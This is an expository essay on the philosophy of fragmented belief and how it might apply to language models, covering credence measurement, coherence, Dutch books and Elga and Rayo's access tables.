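# Fragmented belief in language models: one credence function or many, indexed by prompt

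## What does it mean to ask what a language model believes?

Fragmented belief is the theory that one believer can have several separate bodies of belief, each internally consistent and each guiding behaviour in a different kind of situation. The philosophers David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker and Andy Egan developed it to describe people. It might also apply to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a model can assign a claim one probability under one prompt (the text that a user or another program gives it) and a different probability under another.

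Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models short patient profiles and asked several kinds of question about each. One profile describes a 70-year-old man of normal weight who reports no hypertension, diabetes or cardiovascular disease. In one prompt, they asked for the probability that he has chronic kidney disease. In another, they described a bet in which the model gains some number of points if he has the disease, loses 1 point if he does not, and neither gains nor loses points if it declines.

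Suppose a model answers 30% to the request for a probability (the prompts are real, but the answers are invented). It declines the bet when the gain is 4 points and accepts in about half of repeated trials when the gain is 9, as someone indifferent between accepting and declining would. A bettor who cares only about the average number of points should accept a gain of *r* against a loss of 1 whenever the probability is above 1/(*r* + 1), the bet's break-even point.

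| Gain if the patient is ill | Break-even probability | Average result at 30% | Average result at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 33.3% | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 4 points | 20% | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 points | 10% | +2.0 | 0 |
| 19 points | 5% | +5.0 | +1.0 |

If the model's credence were 30%, it should have taken the bet with a gain of 4 and readily accepted the one with a gain of 9. Its bets fit a credence of 10%, which leaves open what it believes about the patient.

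In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found a gap of this kind between the confidence models state and the bets they make. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, the weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make a decision that had the same payoffs but was described differently. This effect was mostly absent in the strongest model they tested for it, so the invented case probably shows a larger gap than a current leading system would.

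### Credence and coherence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It differs from a belief about probabilities. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that having a 99% credence that Paris is in France means believing it very strongly, not believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France. A credence function, written cr, assigns each proposition the agent's credence in it.

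Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability. Two consequences of the axioms matter most for language models, because experimenters can check them with a pair of questions.

- A claim and its negation sum to 1: cr(p) + cr(not-p) = 1.
  With 0.7 for rain tomorrow, coherence requires 0.3 for no rain, and 0.5 would break the rule.
- A conjunction is no likelier than either of its conjuncts: cr(p and q) ≤ cr(p).
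  With 0.7 for rain, a credence of 0.8 in rain and thunder together would break the rule.

Incoherent probabilities can lead someone to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Someone who pays 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it does not, has spent 1.20 on a pair that always returns 1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures the incoherence of the model GPT-OSS-120B by the profit available to a trader who exploits it. The model answered 14 forecasting questions for each of 100 stock-days (a given stock on a given date). The profit averaged about 0.2% of the amount staked, reached at least 0.1% on 48 of the stock-days, and reached 1% on six. These profits are small, but rounding could explain at most 0.005%.

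The kidney case is different. A credence of 0.3 in disease is consistent with a credence of 0.7 in its absence, and 0.1 is consistent with 0.9, so each number could belong to a coherent credence function. The two numbers conflict only if both are supposed to be one agent's credence in the same claim at the same time.

### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

Inferring a model's beliefs from its outputs requires a view of what a belief is. Much of the discussion of language models relies on interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its behaviour on the assumption that it is rational. Smolin and Wilder take their version from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who require only that the beliefs and desires predict behaviour well enough. Interpretationists do not need to find a belief stored inside the model as a sentence or a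 number. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the name mentalism for the contrasting view that credences are psychologically real states that help cause an agent's actions.

Interpretationism ascribes beliefs and desires together, which complicates the kidney case. The 10% figure rests on the assumption that the model values points evenly. Suppose instead that, for this model, losing a point is nearly four times as bad as gaining one is good. An agent with those values and a credence of 0.30 would decline the bet with a gain of 4, be nearly indifferent at 9 and accept at 19, which is the same pattern that suggested a credence of 10%. So we can't conclude from the betting alone that the model has a second credence. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make sense of different behaviour in betting contexts, and they take no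 stance on whether such effects are irrational.

One could test the suggestion by describing the same payoffs without betting language, for instance as the harms of a missed diagnosis and of a needless test. If the model then behaves as though the probability were 30%, a general dislike of losses is a poor explanation, because the losses are the same.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions without assuming any particular desires. They collected the probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so that neither could influence the other, and looked for patterns that any roughly rational agent would show whatever it wanted. If the stated probability captures everything the agent believes about a patient's illness, then among patients with the same stated probability, the agent's decisions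 should not help predict who is actually ill. In the medical tasks the decisions did help, so the stated probabilities left out some of what guided the choices, although only a little for the strongest models.

### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of words of text. In posttraining, developers adjust it using example conversations and rankings of its responses, in which people favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The weights are fixed when training ends, so ordinary conversation does not alter them.

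In use, the network takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

Software then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the sequence and runs the network again. The context window is the text the network can take into account: the user's question, any instructions the operator placed before it, and what the model has already written in reply. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before an answer. That reasoning entered the context window as the model generated it, and the final number depended on it.

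Because sampling involves chance, the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. How much the answers vary depends partly on temperature, a setting the user controls. Suppose "yes" and "no" have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature leaves the model's weights unchanged but squares the odds, from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, so the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1.

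Every probability a language model produces is conditional on some text. The weights stay the same between conversations, but they produce output only when given an input, and a request for an estimate is a different input from the description of a bet. An experimenter therefore cannot observe the model's credence apart from any prompt. The weights may contain some stable state that all the answers express, but that is a hypothesis about the pattern of answers across prompts.

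### Three ways to read off a credence

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas a credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. If the model gives "yes" a 0.3 chance of being the next token after a question about kidneys, that number alone doesn't establish its credence in any claim about kidneys. A researcher needs a rule for deriving credences from token probabilities, and Hofweber and colleagues construct one in steps.

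They start from the probability of "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?". This comes out too low, because a model can also agree with "yeah" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting and call the total as(p). The total is still too low, since some of the probability goes to evasions such as a remark that an AI cannot discuss the matter. They therefore add up the ways of dissenting as well, ds(p), and take assent as a share of the two:

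cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

For practical work, they suggest an approximation that counts only "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.24, "no" has 0.56 and all other responses together have 0.20, the credence is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.56), or 0.30.

The division makes the shares of "yes" and "no" sum to 1 for any single question, but it does not make the model coherent, because cr(not-p) comes from a second question, "Is it the case that not-p?", for which the network computes fresh probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow a model to have credences that violate the negation rule. They also restrict the formula to what they call revealed belief. The formula would give wrong results for a model able to lie, since its "yes" might contradict what it believes.

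Keeling and Street object that the formula discards too much. "Probably" and "unsure" are neither assent nor dissent, yet they seem to express an attitude to the claim, and it is hard to see how to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues leave hedges out because researchers can study whether a model's hedging matches the strength of its belief only if they measure the two separately, which seems a fair defence. A second objection is harder to answer. The formula yields different credences for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and provides no basis for preferring one of them.

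A simpler method is to ask the model to state the number, as the kidney prompt did. This works even when outsiders cannot see the model's token probabilities, and it lets the model reason before it answers. But the stated number is sampled text, so another run may produce a different one. Repeating the question and looking at the spread of replies helps, though the spread depends on the temperature and the sampling method. A model trained on human writing might also give the figure that a careful person would give without having any matching state of its own.

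The remaining method infers a credence from choices. For a single patient, the experimenter varies the stakes until the model accepts about as often as it declines, then calculates the credence from the break-even formula. Smolin and Wilder instead hold the stakes fixed across many patients, estimate a hidden degree of belief for each patient from the model's various answers, and find the level at which the model is as likely to act as not. With a gain of 9, that level should be 10%. If it is 25%, either the model is not following the payoffs as instructed or something other than the payoffs is affecting its choices. This method ties credence to action, as many philosophers think it should be, but the difficulty about desires applies here too.

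Researchers disagree about whether any of these numbers is a real credence. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who ascribe credences to language models generally mean it literally, that the existence of such credences is plausible but unproven, and that the usual techniques may not track them even if they exist. They criticize methods based on stated numbers, repeated answers and token probabilities, but say little about inferring credences from choices.

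### Five readings of the same answers

If the two answers about the patient recur over many runs, and no plausible attitude to risk explains the betting, there are at least five ways to describe the model.

- One incoherent function. A single belief state lies behind both answers, and it is disordered. Strictly, a function cannot give one proposition two values, so this reading has to treat "he has the disease" and "the bet on his having it would win" as two propositions whose credences ought to match and do not. The trading profits in *Dutch Books for Language Models* are natural evidence for it, but a trader could also profit from several coherent functions that answered different questions.

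- One coherent belief, reported unevenly. The model has a single credence, perhaps 0.3 or perhaps something in between, and the prompts distort its expression to different degrees. A thermometer read through two warped panes of glass would give two readings of one temperature. Like the incoherent function, this is a unified model, meaning a description that uses one belief state to explain everything the agent does at a time.

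- Several fragments of one believer. One coherent credence function guides answers to requests for estimates and another guides bets. Both belong to the same agent, and the type of prompt determines which of them is active.

- Several believers. The 30% and the 10% belong to different agents that run on the same weights. These might be instances (the weights together with one particular text in the context window) or personas, the characters that a model takes on in producing text. Two people who disagree about a patient are not incoherent, and on this reading neither is the model.

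- No believer. There are outputs, and nothing that they express. Millière and Buckner describe the usual sceptical view as the charge that talk of a model's beliefs is a category error born of anthropomorphism, with a milder version on which such talk is a useful fiction. Variation across prompts is itself part of the sceptics' case, since a state that changes whenever the wording does may be too unstable to count as a belief.

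## Why did Lewis, Stalnaker and Egan divide belief into fragments?

The best-known example of fragmented belief is David Lewis's own. He recalls in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he once believed three things about the layout of Princeton, New Jersey.

- Nassau Street runs roughly east-west.
- The railway nearby runs roughly north-south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

Lewis used "roughly" to mean within 20 degrees, which makes the three beliefs inconsistent. If the street is within 20 degrees of east-west and the railway is within 20 degrees of north-south, the angle between them is at least 50 degrees, so they can't be roughly parallel. Any two of the beliefs could be true together. The same problem arises with degrees of belief. At most two of the three claims can be true, so coherent credences in them can't total more than 2, but someone who was 90% confident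 of each would have a total of 2.7.

Lewis doesn't describe how these beliefs affected what he did. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), fills in the behaviour. Suppose that when someone on Nassau Street asks Lewis which way is north, he points across the street. On the train, he answers the same question by pointing along the track. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the railway run parallel, and he gets from one to the other by walking at right angles. To explain all of this with one consistent picture of Princeton, we would have to choose from options like these:

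| Single picture of the town | On the street, points across it for north | On the train, points along the track for north | Walks at right angles between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run east-west | Predicted | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Both run north-south | Not predicted | Predicted | Predicted |
| Street east-west, railway north-south | Predicted | Predicted | Not predicted |
| Both run northeast-southwest | Not predicted | Not predicted | Predicted |

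Each picture gets at least one piece of behaviour wrong. If the street ran east-west and the railway north-south, someone who set off at right angles to the street would walk alongside the railway and never reach it. Norby, a critic of the theory, accepts this point in *Against fragmentation* (2014). Norby retells the story about a man called Magellan and observes that no action would satisfy Magellan's desires if all his beliefs were true, because they can't all be true.

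Lewis explains this by saying that his beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. One fragment included his belief about the street's direction and another his belief about the railway's, while both fragments included the belief that the two were parallel. So on Nassau Street he acted as if the street and the railway both ran east-west, and on the train as if they both ran north-south. When he put the beliefs together, he immediately revised them and concluded that both run northeast-southwest.

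Lewis used the example in an argument about logic. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so a person with inconsistent beliefs would seem committed to believing everything. Some logicians had responded by weakening the rules of inference. Lewis preferred to keep classical logic within each fragment and reject inferences that combine premises from different fragments. On his account, someone believes a claim if it is true according to at least one fragment. Lewis believed each of the three claims about Princeton but not their conjunction, since no fragment contained all three.

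Lewis allowed a stricter standard, on which a person believes only what is true according to every fragment. By that standard, he believed that the street and the railway were parallel but had no belief about which way either ran. Some things a person would openly assert then no longer count as beliefs. Lewis was inclined to think that fragmentation alone contains inconsistency, though he admitted that this would need a strenuous defence.

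### Stalnaker and the problem of logical omniscience

Robert Stalnaker's reason for dividing belief came from his theory of what a belief is. *The Problem of Deduction* (reprinted 2012), the fifth chapter of his book *Inquiry* (1984), starts from the view that we should explain people's attempts to find out about the world as we explain the unreflective behaviour of dogs and children, by their beliefs and desires. This view favours a description of belief that doesn't depend on sentences in the believer's head.

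Stalnaker describes belief in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a recent article on his theory and its successors, sets out the account. An agent's belief state is the set of possible worlds that the agent has not ruled out, and the agent believes a claim exactly when it is true in all of those worlds.

This definition has an awkward consequence. Suppose someone believes that the power in her house is out and that her computer won't start if the power is out. Four kinds of world matter here.

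| Kind of world | Does "the power is out" leave it open? | Does "if the power is out, the computer won't start" leave it open? |
|---|---|---|
| Power on, computer starts | No | Yes |
| Power on, computer doesn't start | No | Yes |
| Power out, computer starts | Yes | No |
| Power out, computer doesn't start | Yes | Yes |

If both beliefs belong to one belief state, that state contains only worlds of the last kind. The computer fails to start in all of them, so by definition she already believes that it won't start. By the same reasoning, she believes every consequence of her beliefs, however remote. A mathematical truth is true in every possible world, so anyone who believes one such truth believes them all. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. It is a serious problem for a theory of human belief because people plainly miss consequences of what they believe.

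If she has separate belief states, she can believe both premises without believing the conclusion that the computer won't start. One state could contain the worlds marked "yes" in the middle column of the table, and another those marked "yes" in the right-hand column. Each state includes some worlds where the computer starts, so neither contains the belief that it won't. She can learn that it won't start by combining the two states.

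Stalnaker introduced the separate states partly to escape this difficulty, but he also thought that people's behaviour gives us grounds for them. One belief state may correctly explain what a person does in one kind of context, or for one kind of action, while a different state explains what she does elsewhere. He added that she need not switch back and forth, because "the agent might, at the same time, be in two stable belief states". His 1991 paper on logical omniscience gives an example, which Egan elaborates, of a shrewd chess player who sits in a common room winning his game while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about theirs. We need a belief state full of sound strategy to explain his moves and another to explain his advice, though he is playing and talking at once.

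Fragmentation is an incomplete answer to the logical problem, because each fragment is still a set of worlds and is therefore still logically perfect. Schwarz, in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* (2004), describes a weak chess player who knows the rules, sees the position and chooses the worse of two moves. The rules and the position together settle which move is better. If fragmentation explains his mistake, the fragment he used to decide must have lacked either the rules or the position. But he was using both when he chose.

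*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* adapts a similar objection from Bjerring and Tang. In their example, someone can see that one formula entails a second and that the second entails a third, but can't see that the first entails the third. If a single coherent fragment guides her answers about the two easy steps, it also contains the hard one, so she should be able to answer a question about that too. The only reason to assign the easy steps to different fragments would be to save the theory. Schwarz adds that if every calculation joined two parts of a person's beliefs, nearly every mathematical belief would need its own compartment. And since every fragment already contains every necessary truth, Stalnaker has to say that in mathematics we learn information about symbols.

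Stalnaker supported fragmentation with an imagined machine that receives two whole numbers. One component works out whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together, their outputs settle whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on that fact until someone adds a third component to combine them. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that the machine fits another explanation equally well, on which a thinker can't use some of the information she has because of limits in how her mind processes representations, and her beliefs need not be divided.

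The argument from logical omniscience therefore gives fragmentation only partial support, and even less for anyone who doesn't accept that beliefs are sets of worlds. Egan thinks philosophers undersell fragmentation when they treat it as a defence of the possible-worlds account. He argues for it using everyday behaviour that is hard to explain with any unified model.

### Recall, recognition and a power cut

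Egan says that on a unified model, all of a person's beliefs are "always on". Any belief that helps explain one of her actions is part of the same state that has to explain everything else she is doing or is disposed to do at the time. He describes three kinds of case in which this fails. One is inconsistent belief, as in Lewis's beliefs about Princeton. In the other two, the person need not believe anything false.

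One reason to divide belief into fragments is the difference between recall and recognition. If someone asks Lucille for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. If someone asks whether the child's name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Both answers depend on the same piece of information, but it is hard to say what her credence in it was before anyone asked. A high credence would explain her confident "yes" but not her failure to answer the open question. If her credence was low, or spread over many names, her "yes" is unexplained. A middling credence should have made her hesitate when she heard the name.

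The pattern is common. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe Jack, who can't name the person in apartment 23-H but, when someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. They compare his memory to a telephone book sorted by name, which has the same listings as one sorted by number but is nearly useless to someone who has only a number.

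Egan's remaining case, which happened to a friend of his from graduate school, illustrates the difference between not knowing something and failing to use it. The power went out during a thunderstorm, and the television went dark. The friend thought, "I can't watch the movie anymore," and went upstairs to check email on the computer. When the computer didn't start, the friend was embarrassed.

The friend's embarrassment shows that they already knew computers need electricity and that a power cut affects the whole house. Someone who had never learned that computers need electricity would have been puzzled instead. If asked at almost any time whether the computer would work without power, the friend would have thought the answer obvious. Yet the friend went upstairs deliberately and for a purpose, which made sense only if the computer was likely to work. A single consistent belief state can't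 include both that expectation and the knowledge that rules it out.

### Would one incoherent state do as well?

Egan argues that we should respond to these problems by giving up the assumption that a person has a single belief state, rather than the assumption that belief states are coherent. The natural alternative is to keep one belief state and allow it to be incoherent, since people are not ideal reasoners and the problems may come from demanding too much consistency.

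Lucille is the clearest case because her beliefs contain no inconsistency. The information about Gretl affects one of her answers but not the other. An incoherent credence function could assign 0.9 both to the claim that the child's name was Gretl and to the claim that it wasn't, but each number would stay the same whichever question she heard, so the function couldn't represent the information as available for one question and unavailable for the other.

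An imperfect single state can partly explain the power cut. Suppose the friend believes both premises, that the power is out and that the computer needs power, but not the conclusion that the computer won't start. The friend has then missed an inference, which fits the walk upstairs. But on the usual view, a person who believes something is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if it were true. Going upstairs doesn't get the email read in any possible world where both premises are true, so if both had guided the friend's choice, the friend would have stayed downstairs. On this view, at least one premise must have been inactive when the friend decided, which can't happen in a single state that is always active. A defender of the processing explanation would say instead that both premises were active but the friend hadn't yet combined them. This seems a reasonable description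 of someone distracted by a storm, which makes the power cut weaker evidence for fragments than Lucille's case.

Saying that Lewis's beliefs were inconsistent doesn't do much to explain the Nassau Street case either, even though it is true. It is hard to say how someone would act if he believed that a town had an impossible layout. He might choose directions at random or adopt an unusual geometry, but Lewis did neither. In each setting he acted as if he had a sensible map, and the inconsistency appears only when we compare the settings.

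Egan assumes that Lucille's two questions concern a single proposition. In *Questions in Action*, Hoek (2022) rejects that assumption and so avoids fragments. He holds that every belief is an answer to a particular question and guides a person's choices only when she faces that question. In one of his examples, Juliet finds a note with a smudged telephone number and can read only the last four digits, 6300. She recognises the number as Romeo's and goes to his house. Later, in a phone booth, she can't remember how his number ends. According to Hoek, she has an answer to "Whose number ends in 6300?" but none to "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?", although the two answers would be true in the same circumstances. He treats such answers as different beliefs within one belief state, which need not be consistent or closed under deduction.

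In 1991 Stalnaker considered tying beliefs to questions and decided against it. He could see how the idea would work for people who staff information booths, but not how it would apply to rational action in general. Hoek replies that choices raise questions too. A shopper deciding how many eggs to buy faces the question of how many go into a carbonara for four. If Hoek is right, Lucille's case, like Juliet's, gives us reason to abandon a single state that assigns each proposition one credence for all purposes, but we don't have to accept several states.

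### From one map to an atlas

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer. Egan adopts Seth Yalcin's suggestion that we think of belief instead as an atlas, from which we select the map for the occasion. The theorist then uses a set of credence functions, each internally coherent, instead of a single one. Lucille's atlas includes a map with Gretl's name on it, which guides her when she hears the name, and another without it, which guides her when she has to come up with the name herself.

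The set of maps alone doesn't determine when a person uses each one. A counterpart of Lewis could have the same two maps of Princeton but use them the other way round, following the north-south map on the street and the east-west one on the train, and he would behave quite differently from Lewis. A fragmented model therefore has to pair each belief state with the behaviour it guides, as Elga and Rayo do in what they call an access table.

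Egan has argued since 2008 that fragmentation can limit the damage from unreliable ways of forming beliefs, and nothing above implies that it is a defect.

### Why fragments must show up in behaviour

Lewis wrote that something about how a body of beliefs is stored, or about how it is used, keeps it from appearing all at once. For an interpretationist, who attributes beliefs in order to make sense of behaviour, storage and use are not equally important. Schwarz argues that on such a view it isn't enough for two beliefs to be in different parts of the brain. If someone's beliefs are divided between a compartment in which she believes a claim and one in which she doesn't, her behaviour has to meet roughly these conditions:

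- In some contexts, the best explanation of some of her actions assumes that she takes the claim to be true.
- In other contexts, the best explanation of some of her actions assumes that she doesn't take it to be true.
- A change of belief can't account for the difference.

With the dispositions Egan gives him, Lewis meets all of them. While he stood on Nassau Street, he was already disposed to point along the track the next time he took the train, so he didn't revise his view of Princeton each time he boarded.

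The conditions are harder to satisfy than they look, because a simple interpretation with one belief state usually explains behaviour better than a fragmented one. If someone says that he is a vegetarian while eating a steak, we suspect that he didn't mean what he said or has an unusual idea of what a vegetarian is, rather than that his beliefs are fragmented. Schwarz treats fragmentation as a last resort when such explanations fail. He thinks it may be justified for a split-brain patient who points correctly to an object when asked while sincerely saying that he has no idea where it is.

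Some philosophers who accept fragmentation don't share this emphasis on behaviour. Egan reports that Bendana and Mandelbaum want fragments to correspond to how a mind stores its representations. Elga and Rayo are closer to Schwarz, since their descriptions leave open what mechanism makes information available in one situation but not another.

Schwarz's standard is demanding for language models too. Finding that a network encodes facts about kidney disease in two places would not by itself give an interpretationist grounds to speak of two fragments. The invented model that answers 30% but bets as though the probability were 10% comes closer, because the difference is in its behavior. An interpretationist would still have to rule out that the model is averse to losing points, and that it simply revised its estimate, since the description of the bet might give it some reason to do so.

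## How does a set of context-indexed credence functions work?

Elga and Rayo's access table is part of a decision theory for people who don't know all of logic. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), they imagine that Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless John Watson gives the right answer to a difficult logic problem by noon. Experienced logicians would need hours, and noon is seconds away. Watson then learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. It is plainly reasonable for him to look at it.

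Standard decision theory can't explain why. It gives an agent one coherent credence function and ranks options by expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A coherent function assigns 1 to every logical truth, so Watson would already be certain of the answer. Looking at the note would take a little effort and tell him nothing new.

A natural repair is to keep one function, q, that assigns a number to each sentence but doesn't have to obey the probability axioms. Watson can then have a low credence in the right answer, so he has a reason to look at the note. But he can also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which would be irrational in anyone who understands "and". So we want a rule that requires Watson to respect only the obvious entailments.

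Elga and Rayo prove that no such rule exists for a single function. They say that q respects an entailment from A to B when q(A) ≤ q(B). Take a proof in which each sentence obviously entails the next. If Watson respects every step, then

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

and so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). The entailment from the first sentence to the last may be far from obvious, since long proofs often consist of obvious steps. If Watson is 99% confident of the premises, he has to be at least 99% confident of a conclusion that he may never have considered.

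The proof is sound, but someone could still defend the single credence function. Suppose Watson's credence is 0.99 in the premises of a ten-step proof and 0.50 in its conclusion. His credence has to fall somewhere, but no single fall needs to exceed 0.049. We could ask him to respect obvious entailments only roughly, to within five percentage points a step. He could then be slightly more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny", which Elga and Rayo would count as irrational. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so rough respect may be the most we could measure. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, doubts that we want a pass-or-fail test of logical competence and would consider a graded one. Elga and Rayo present fragmentation as one approach worth investigating, and their argument seems to me to support about that much.

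They also raise a practical difficulty for incoherent functions. Someone who has to press a piano key with her left hand could use her ring finger, which is both the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If her credences are incoherent, using that finger may have one expected utility under the first description and a different one under the second, and the theorist needs a reason to prefer one of them. A language model's prompt supplies a description, so the choice is less arbitrary than it is for a pianist.

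### The table and the choice rule

The alternative is to give the agent several coherent functions. Elga and Rayo introduce the idea with two people working on a crossword who have to complete an English word:

_ _ _ _ M T

Both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. One of them fills in DREA, while the other scratches his head and leaves the squares blank. Yet he would spell the word correctly in an essay, and he would say yes if someone asked him whether "dreamt" ends in MT. Elga and Rayo say that he has the information he needs but can't get at it for the purpose of filling in the blanks. Part of his access table looks like this:

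| Choice condition | Credence function | Credence that "dreamt" is a word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind | P₁ | High |
| Working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind | P₂ | Low |

A row pairs a choice condition, which is a type of situation in which the agent acts, with a credence function that obeys the probability axioms. The functions assign probabilities to sets of possible worlds, not to sentences. If we write P_c for the function in the row for condition c, the fragmented choice rule is that an agent in condition c should choose an option with the highest expected utility according to P_c. For an option *a* whose value V depends on which of several states *s* obtains, that quantity is

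EU_c(a) = Σ P_c(s) × V(a, s)

with the sum taken over the states. An agent whose table has one row is an ordinary coherent agent, and for her the rule is the standard one.

The theorist assigns the table and applies the rule from outside, so the agent need not do any arithmetic or know that she has a table. The rule also takes the active row as given. Egan describes someone who has promised to pick up his children from school but doesn't have the promise in mind and stays at his desk writing comments on a paper. He may be maximising expected utility by the credences he is using. His mistake was using those credences instead of the ones that included the promise, and the fragmented choice rule cannot represent that mistake.

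Elga and Rayo mention two ways to extend the table. A row could pair the credence function with a value function, so that what the agent wants also varies with the situation. Or a row could contain a set of such pairs, for an agent whose credences and values are imprecise. Elga and Rayo also leave the theorist some choice about how finely to divide the conditions.

### Coherence among the sentences in mind

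In Elga and Rayo's account, a row can be coherent without containing all of logic, so Watson's problem doesn't return. This is possible because they distinguish a sentence from what it expresses. Whether a sentence is true in a possible world depends partly on what its words mean there, and in some worlds "and" doesn't have its usual meaning. A coherent function can therefore give some probability to worlds where "It is sunny and windy" is true and "It is sunny" is false. Elga and Rayo call the information that rules out such worlds logical information.

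They then require each row to include some of this information. A sentence is salient in a condition if the agent has it in the forefront of her mind. An agent who understands "not", "or" and "and" must be certain, in each condition, that these words work normally when applied to the sentences salient there. Elga and Rayo prove that this requirement is equivalent to a local form of coherence. The negation and conjunction rules have to hold for any salient sentences A and B, and so does a rule for "or":

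P_c(A or B) = P_c(A) + P_c(B) − P_c(A and B)

The rules cover only the sentences that are salient, so the agent can fall short of logical omniscience. She would be logically omniscient if the rules had to hold for all sentences in every row. Suppose she has in mind "It is sunny" and "It is windy and raining", but not "It is raining" on its own. She has to be at least as confident that it is windy and raining as she is that it is sunny and windy and raining. But she doesn't have to be at least as confident that it is raining as she is that it is windy and raining. Elga and Rayo concede that in a realistic case she would probably have "It is raining" in mind as well.

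The chain argument no longer applies, because the agent respects each obvious step in the row where that step's sentences are salient, and no single function has to respect every step. Elga and Rayo conclude that logical competence is a property of the whole table. Their example is the logician Gottlob Frege, who understood the system he had invented but didn't see that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him. Each obvious inference was in some row of Frege's table, but no row contained all of them, and the instance of his fifth axiom that led to the contradiction wasn't salient to him before he read the letter.

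Even local coherence is a demanding requirement. Sinan Dogramaci gave Elga and Rayo the example of a poker player who is considering whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. She assigns 4/52 to an ace, 13/52 to a heart and 1/52 to the ace of hearts. She must then assign exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart" to satisfy the rule for "or", but many sensible players wouldn't. Elga and Rayo accept this as a limitation of a simple model. Egan remarks that everyone he knows would fail the test, including some accomplished logicians.

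### What attention does

Attention can change which row is active. When "dreamt" comes to the struggling solver's mind, he moves from the row with P₂ to the row with P₁ and fills in the blanks. He already had both rows, so he hasn't learned anything about spelling.

In a train of thought, attention also changes what the rows contain. Elga and Rayo propose that whenever an agent enters a new condition c, she conditions every row of her table on O_c, the logical information that is obvious in c. For every condition d, the function P_d(·) becomes P_d(· | O_c).

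They illustrate this with another of Moriarty's schemes. For £5, Watson can buy a ticket that pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see that at a glance. If he gave it a probability of 20%, he would expect an average profit of £15 from the ticket. Before deciding, he attends to "S" and "not-W", and it becomes obvious to him when "S and not-W" is true. He then attends to "S and not-W" together with "S" and sees that the left-hand side is true exactly when it is sunny. By the same method, he finds that the right-hand side is true only when it is windy and not sunny. Each step removes some worlds from every row. After the last step, every row gives the whole sentence a probability of 0, so Watson declines the bet.

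The fragmented choice rule also applies to the decision to think about a particular part of the sentence, using the row that is active beforehand. Watson expects to learn more from a part he hasn't examined than from a childhood memory, so if he wants the money he should examine that part. Elga and Rayo admit that this threatens to start a regress, because deciding whether to deliberate is itself a kind of deliberation that takes time and effort.

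Egan thinks it is far too demanding to require each insight to update every row. To explain why Watson turns down the ticket, we only need to update the row he is using. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that a more general theory probably wouldn't update every row, and that they assumed perfect memory for simplicity.

Egan's weaker version fits a language model much better. A model that reasons before answering can use the result of each step in the next, but only within that conversation, because its weights don't change. A model that worked out in one conversation that Moriarty's sentence is contradictory would start the next with its original table and might buy the ticket, whereas Watson would have to forget what he had learned to make the same mistake.

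### Two confused witnesses

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo argue that a description of a divided mind has to include the conditions under which the person draws on each piece of information. Their example is a witness to a crime who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but who just as confidently helps a police sketch artist draw a man with a fat, beardless face. It is hard to say what she believes about the beard when she is at home and not thinking about the crime.

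If we say she believes the man had one, we predict the wrong sketch, and if we say she believes he had none, we predict the wrong choice from the line-up. If we say she is very unsure, we should expect her to hesitate, which she never does. Saying that she is confused, or that she believes both things, would not distinguish her from another witness whose dispositions are the other way round.

| | Picks from a line-up | Has the artist draw |
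|---|---|---|
| Original witness | Men with beards | A man without a beard |
| Swapped witness | Men without beards | A man with a beard |

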